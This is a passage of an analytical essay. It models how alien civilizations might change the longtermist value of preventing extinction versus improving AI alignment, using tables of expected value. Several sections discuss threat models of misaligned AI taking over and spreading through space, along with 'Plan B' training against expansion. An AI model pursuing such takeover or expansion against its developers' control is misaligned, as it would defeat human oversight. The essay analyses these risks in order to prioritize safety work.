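To test this, suppose a good future is worth 1 and any other future is worth 0. Suppose also that humanity starts with a 50% chance of a good future, and that a large shared effort could raise it to 60%. V is then 0.5 and V+ is 0.6, which is 20% higher. If we assign V to aliens, v is 1 compared with humanity before the effort, but 0.83 compared with humanity after it. To stay within Riché's 1%, the whole effort could raise our chance only from 50% to 50.5%.

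That fits badly with his case for prioritizing alignment. He wants longtermists to work more on raising the probability that our SFC is aligned, which is hard to justify if everyone's combined work achieves a gain of half a percentage point. The reply is more reasonable for one person or one grant, whose effect on the future may well be under 1%, but MacAskill had asked what would happen if everyone worked on it.

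A better answer for Riché is that the expected value of any SFC, including humanity's, should include the effort we expect that civilization to make. If a typical alien civilization also raises its chance from 50% to 60%, v is one again, and humanity would stand out only through an unusual amount of effort or skill.

This leaves MacAskill's comparison with a random civilization, where I think he asks for slightly too much. A driver can know her own speed, and that speeding causes crashes, without knowing how fast other people drive. Similarly, we might know that careful work on AI improves our future without knowing whether other civilizations are more careful.

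If alignment work predictably improves the far future, at least some of a civilization's present characteristics have predictable effects. Riché then can't rely on the claim that we can predict almost nothing about outcomes from founders' traits. He has to rely more on our ignorance of how typical we are, or on the contests and convergence, which he has outlined but not yet measured.

### Would the aliens be conscious?

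The astrobiologist who commented on *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* had a more basic worry, that aliens might behave much as we do but feel nothing. If they replaced us, the universe could be full of activity but contain nobody whose life goes well or badly.

Riché gave three reasons why this might not lower v very much:

- Consciousness may come in degrees. Each of us knows only that our own level is above zero, so we should assume that humans are about average.
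- If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, we have no reason to think that alien founders would create fewer conscious descendants than we would. If it has a large effect, evolution is more likely to have selected for it elsewhere too.
- We don't know how the consciousness of founders affects that of their descendants, which may be artificial. Unconscious founders might still produce conscious successors, and conscious founders might not.

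The commenter liked the first point but thought consciousness probably has a threshold as well as a scale. Some machinery, such as neurons, can produce it, and other kinds may not be able to. Any alien intelligent enough to cross space would then be either conscious enough or not conscious. With so much at stake, the commenter would not change strategy without meeting the aliens and testing them against a perfect theory of consciousness.

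Suppose there is an 80% chance that alien founders are conscious, and that if they are, their SFC is worth as much as ours. If unconscious founders always produce a worthless future, v is 0.8. If they produce half as much value as we would, because some of their descendants are conscious, v is 0.9. Only a strong belief that alien consciousness is rare would lower v to 0.25 in this way. Demanding a perfect test would let a small chance of an empty universe decide the question, even though v already accounts for that loss.

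Elsewhere in the symposium, a participant writing as finm thinks octopuses are conscious. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm with a very basic nervous system, so either consciousness evolved more than once or a very simple nervous system is enough for it. Either possibility makes consciousness seem less of a fluke. But octopuses have neurons, so the commenter's threshold might still lie between systems with neurons and systems without them.

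Still, we know that humans are conscious and don't know that aliens are. By itself this puts v below one, and Riché's three answers to this worry raise v without bringing it all the way to one.

### Whose values count?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's appeal to reflected preferences is strongest under moral anti-realism. Riché concedes in his introduction that Civ-Similarity can fail for someone who cares only about their own precise values. He says this would also require that alien founders' values be much more varied than human ones, and that the person be fairly confident humans will succeed in building an SFC that follows those precise values.

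Riché's main defence is that he is addressing impartial longtermists. In a reply under *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, he explained that under moral realism, impartiality means something like finding the best values to pursue, and under anti-realism, it means giving human and alien values roughly equal standing. The second definition already assumes much of the hypothesis. An anti-realist with no special attachment to humanity can care equally about every sentient being and still think that suffering is bad even where aliens are indifferent to it. She then has reason to ask which civilization would prevent more suffering.

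It is also unclear whether other humans would pursue her values. In the symposium, MacAskill was sceptical that people would converge on the correct moral views and act on them. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and anti-realist, expected people to keep disagreeing about questions such as population ethics and which beings are conscious. The more specific a person's values are, the less she can expect either humans or aliens to pursue them. Values lower v when humans widely share them and aliens mostly lack them.

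Some people think there is such a set. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives off-the-cuff odds for different futures. Humans with the help of superintelligent AI would almost always reach a "strong utopia", which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value. Aliens with the same help would reach a strong or weak utopia only about 2% of the time. About 43% of their futures would be "pretty good", and most of the rest would be mediocre.

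Even if we count a pretty good future as half as valuable as a utopia and ignore the few dystopias, these odds make an alien future worth about 0.24 times as much as a human one. If humans and aliens are equally likely to get that kind of help, and the other outcomes are worth little, v is also about 0.24, just below Riché's 80% interval. These odds are guesses, as are his, and the two sets of guesses differ by a factor of about four. Most of the disagreement is over how much of what we value other species would also value.

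## What would follow for extinction risk and AI safety

At Riché's ratio of 0.75 (0.84 × 0.90, rounded), extinction would eliminate only a quarter of the value of our far future, so preventing it would be worth 75% less to a longtermist than if no alien civilization ever settled the space we would have settled.

The practical consequences of the hypothesis mostly concern AI, because little grant money outside AI depends on it. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy gave 18.4% of its 2024 grant budget to risks from advanced AI and 4.0% to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Another 15.7% went to general capacity building for catastrophic risks, some of it for AI safety.

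### A hundred futures

Several readers of *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* could not follow Riché's distinction between the old target, a space-faring civilization (SFC) *and* alignment, and the new one, alignment *given* an SFC. One reader suggested that a concrete story would help, and Riché's later model provides enough numbers to construct one.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures, split as in Riché's optimistic scenario:

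- In 50, humanity creates an aligned SFC, worth 1 each.
- In 25, a misaligned AI spreads through space. These are worth 0.
- In 25, alignment fails and nothing from Earth ever spreads.

Humanity's SFC is aligned in 50 of 75 cases, so its expected value is 0.67. With a ratio of 0.75, the aliens who take over our share in the last group of futures produce an expected value of 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5.

Someone who ignores aliens would consider the last two groups equally worthless. Once aliens count, a misaligned AI that spreads is worse than extinction, which was also the conclusion reached in the early reply to Riché's forum question.

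In symbols, the expected value of the future is

U = S × P(A|S) + (1 − S) × C

S is the chance that Earth produces an SFC (0.75 in the example), P(A|S) is the chance that such an SFC is aligned (0.67), and C is the value aliens would produce if Earth did not produce one (0.5).

The value of each kind of work is the gain from moving one future from one group to another. Preventing extinction adds an SFC to a future that would have had none, and that SFC has the usual two-in-three chance of being aligned. The gain is 0.67 if there are no aliens, but only 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17 if there are. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading gains nothing without aliens and 0.5 with them. Turning a misaligned SFC into an aligned one gains 1 either way.

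Riché includes a fourth option that splits effort equally between survival and alignment. He thinks the AI safety community does roughly this now.

| Work | No aliens | Ratio 0.75 | No aliens, adjusted | Ratio 0.75, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Improving alignment, given an SFC | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
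| Half survival, half alignment | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Alignment keeps its full value partly because Riché holds S fixed, so every newly aligned future replaces one in which a misaligned AI spreads. Ordinary alignment research would presumably also replace some futures in which nothing spreads. Those futures are now worth 0.5 and make up half of the misaligned futures, so the average gain would fall from 1 to 0.75, which is still the largest gain available.

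### Adjusting for difficulty

The adjusted columns account for some probabilities being harder to change than others. A 50% chance is presumably easier to raise by one percentage point than a 98% chance. Riché assumes that a given effort shifts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount. The probability then changes in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%.

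For preventing extinction, p is S, so the factor p(1 − p) is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Multiplying by this factor reduces the gain from 0.67 to 0.12 without aliens, and from 0.17 to 0.03 with them. The chance that a misaligned AI does not expand into space is 0.5, which makes the factor 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The gain from raising that chance is therefore 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.12. For alignment, the factor is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22.

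Riché's adjustment applies two probabilities to all 100 futures, which seems to be a mistake. The chance that a misaligned AI doesn't spread matters only in the 50 misaligned futures, and the chance that an SFC is aligned matters only in the 75 futures that have one. With the correction, keeping a misaligned AI from spreading is worth 0.06 and improving alignment is worth 0.17. The former is then worth 38% as much as the latter, rather than Riché's 56%, but the ranking stays the same.

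In Riché's pessimistic scenario, only one future in a hundred is aligned. Before any adjustment, preventing extinction gains 0.005 and stopping the spread of a misaligned AI gains 0.015. Both gains are tiny because the model links alien prospects to ours, so if we almost always fail at alignment, the aliens who replace us mostly fail too.

### Other values of the ratio

Riché did not publish results for the lower estimates of s. The figures below are a recalculation that keeps v at 0.9, uses the optimistic scenario and leaves out the adjustment for difficulty.

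| Estimate of s | Ratio | Preventing extinction | Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, counting copies (84%) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Finnveden, counting copies (64%) | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Cook, plain CDT (50% or less) | 0.45 or less | 0.37 or more | 0.30 or less |
| Finnveden, plain CDT (1% or less) | 0.01 or less | 0.66 or more | 0.01 or less |

Stopping the spread of a misaligned AI gains more than preventing extinction whenever the ratio is above one half. The ratio is above one half in both estimates that count copies and below it in both CDT estimates, so the order of these two priorities depends on whether to count copies. Improving alignment gains more than either in every row.

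Uncertainty about v matters as much. Riché's 80% interval for v, from 0.25 to 2, gives ratios from 0.21 to 1.68 if s is 0.84. Preventing extinction keeps 79% of its value at a ratio of 0.21, but its value is negative at 1.68 because the aliens would do better than we would. Riché notes that people who think humanity is especially bad at alignment, or has especially worrying values, should expect a high ratio. The model covers only the far future, so even when it gives a negative value, it doesn't count the billions of people whom extinction would kill.

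### Plan B

Riché uses the term "Plan B AI safety" for work on what happens if alignment fails. One of its goals is to make a misaligned AI less likely to colonize space. An AI with almost any large goal might expand to get more resources. Riché's example is training early AI systems to actively prefer *not* to colonize space. If a system turned out to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, its developers could remove the preference later.

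Plan B requires training to instil a preference against expansion in an AI that it has failed to give good values. Riché expects this to be feasible as long as developers have some power over what their systems value. But he also quotes Lukas Finnveden on the hope that AIs will be nice because we train them to be. Finnveden remarks that if AIs have disempowered humanity, we evidently did not have much control over their values. Plan B could still work if a preference against expansion is much easier to instil than good values, but nobody has shown that it is.

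Developers would also have to remove the preference if the AI turned out to be aligned. In the hundred futures, each misaligned AI kept from spreading adds 0.5, and each aligned civilization accidentally kept from spreading subtracts 0.5. Suppose the preference restrained the AI in 5 of the 25 futures where it would have spread. If developers then failed to remove it in 5 of the 50 aligned futures, the loss would cancel the whole benefit.

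### What the model assumes

Riché describes zero as a middle-ground estimate of the value of a future run by misaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that such an AI may create something of value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have suggested that it might do harm.

Plan B is quite sensitive to this. Suppose misaligned AIs, whether human-made or alien, all produce the same fraction of the value of an aligned one. In the optimistic scenario, stopping our misaligned AI from spreading is worthwhile if that fraction is below two thirds. In the pessimistic scenario, the fraction has to be below about 6%, because the alien AIs that would replace ours are probably misaligned too. Plan B is therefore more useful if humans are unusually likely to fail at alignment than if all civilizations are likely to fail.

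If a misaligned AI would cause serious suffering, Plan B is worth doing even if there are no alien civilizations. If an aligned SFC has a value of 1, an AI that does half as much harm as that SFC does good has a value of −0.5 when it spreads, whether or not another civilization would have colonized the same space.

The model also assumes that C stays fixed when humanity gets better at alignment. Riché justifies this by assuming that our choices are uncorrelated with those of other spacefaring civilizations in the same reachable universe, which fits the minimal view that we control only our exact copies. On broader versions of evidential decision theory, our work on alignment is evidence that neighbouring civilizations work on it too. If their chance of alignment rose in step with ours, the gain from alignment work in the example would be 1.25 instead of 1.

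If other civilizations also neglected survival, fewer neighbours would be left to replace us, but this matters less. In Riché's simplest model of density, losing a tenth of the other civilizations lowers the recovered share from 84% to about 81%. Only a much larger loss could overturn the argument.

### What would anyone do differently?

At the symposium Tremlett organized, Lizka asked what people would work on differently if they came to favour improving the future over preventing extinction. Another participant found it surprisingly hard to think of examples. More caution and wisdom in the transition to superintelligent AI seemed to help with both.

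Part of the difficulty is the definition of extinction. The debate week's statement, at the top of the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread*, compared reducing the chance of our extinction with increasing the value of futures where we survive. It used "extinction" in much the same sense as Riché does. MacAskill pointed out in the symposium that on this definition most AI safety work counts as improving the future.

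If S is nearly one, the two targets Riché distinguishes are nearly the same. The participant finm put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, and struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe in which no AI survived. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1% to 5%. He had in mind an event that kills humans and most other mammals, after which technological intelligence never evolves again.

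Riché thinks S is further from one. An AI may be able to destroy humanity before it can keep itself running without us, and developers may train early systems not to value their own survival. Conflicts between AIs might also move so fast that the AIs have little time to think. These are reasons to doubt that S is 99%, but they don't establish the 75% in the optimistic scenario. That figure comes from assuming that half of misaligned futures produce no SFC.

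If Riché is right, some work that mainly prevents extinction by early misaligned AI might lose part of its value. He calls his specific examples speculative.

Several voters in the *Discussion Thread* thought that improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction but was much harder. Riché replied that alignment and AI governance are among the best ways to improve the future, and that they overlap heavily with work to prevent extinction. He also noted that his critics contradict each other, since some say the two kinds of work are the same while others say that one is far more tractable.

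A LessWrong reader asked whether "alignment" must then stop meaning alignment with human values. For Riché's purposes it must, because the model gives an aligned SFC a value of 1 for pursuing some ideal moral value. An AI that perfectly obeyed people who wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments to themselves would not count as aligned in this sense. Much current work aims to make AI do what its operators intend, and it raises P(A|S) only to the extent that the operators want something good.

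### How much should this move anyone?

MacAskill told Riché in the symposium that he had for some time counted aliens as a reason to favour improving the future over preventing total extinction, but he thought they could lower the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it by a factor of four, and a ratio of 0.9 lowers it by a factor of ten. Riché said that for a larger reduction, we would have to learn that another civilization would arise on Earth soon after us, or that intelligent life is much more common than we think, for example because it can appear around long-lived red dwarf stars.

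A factor of four could change the priorities of a funder who thinks the two causes are about equally good, but not those of a funder who thinks a dollar spent on preventing extinction does twenty times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere.

An astrobiologist who commented on Riché's introduction thought the argument was more speculative than the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, which people don't act on either. The commenter preferred to plan for the next few thousand years, or for the Solar System alone. Planning on that scale avoids Riché's conclusion, because aliens are unlikely to arrive in time to replace us here. But it also excludes nearly all of the roughly 10²² star systems that Forethought counts as accessible, which were most of the reason extinction seemed so much worse than other disasters.

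The objection from cluelessness is harder to answer. It holds that we can't tell whether work to prevent extinction does good or harm. But improving alignment given an SFC gains 1 at every value of v, so cluelessness about aliens undermines the case for preventing extinction without affecting Riché's first priority. This reply doesn't work for someone who also doubts that we can predict the effects of alignment work over billions of years.

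### Work since the debate

Little of the later writing on extinction and better futures has taken up the argument. In August 2025 MacAskill began a series of essays with *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* It uses a model, set out in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), in which the value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do. MacAskill supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, achieves 10% of its potential value. The loss from not flourishing is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times the loss from not surviving, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

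"Not surviving" here covers both extinction and takeover by a valueless AI, each counted as worth about zero. Under Riché's argument, the two differ. Suppose each makes up half of the 20%, and that the AI always spreads. At a ratio of 0.75, the loss from extinction falls to a quarter of what it was, and the loss from takeover doesn't change. The total loss from not surviving falls to 0.0125, and four fifths of it comes from takeover. The loss from not flourishing is then about 58 times as large.

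Riché wrote in a comment on MacAskill's post that extinction leaves a future of near-zero value under causal decision theory but not under evidential decision theory. He guessed that including this would add a lot of complexity without changing the conclusions much. The comment has no visible reply.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from January 2026, does not cite Riché. It mentions aliens only when discussing theories on which total value has an upper limit, where the amount of value elsewhere in the universe affects how much our own actions matter. It does not discuss whether aliens would use the resources we leave behind. Yet its main definition concerns the difference that human-originating life makes to the value of the universe, and calculating that difference would require subtracting the value of whatever aliens would have done without us.

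In one of its examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all future civilization 5% worse. Forethought considers this a bad trade, as it would be if the future became anything more than 1% worse. After the subtraction, with a ratio of 0.75, removing the risk gains only 0.25%, so a government that made the future 0.5% worse would do more harm than good.
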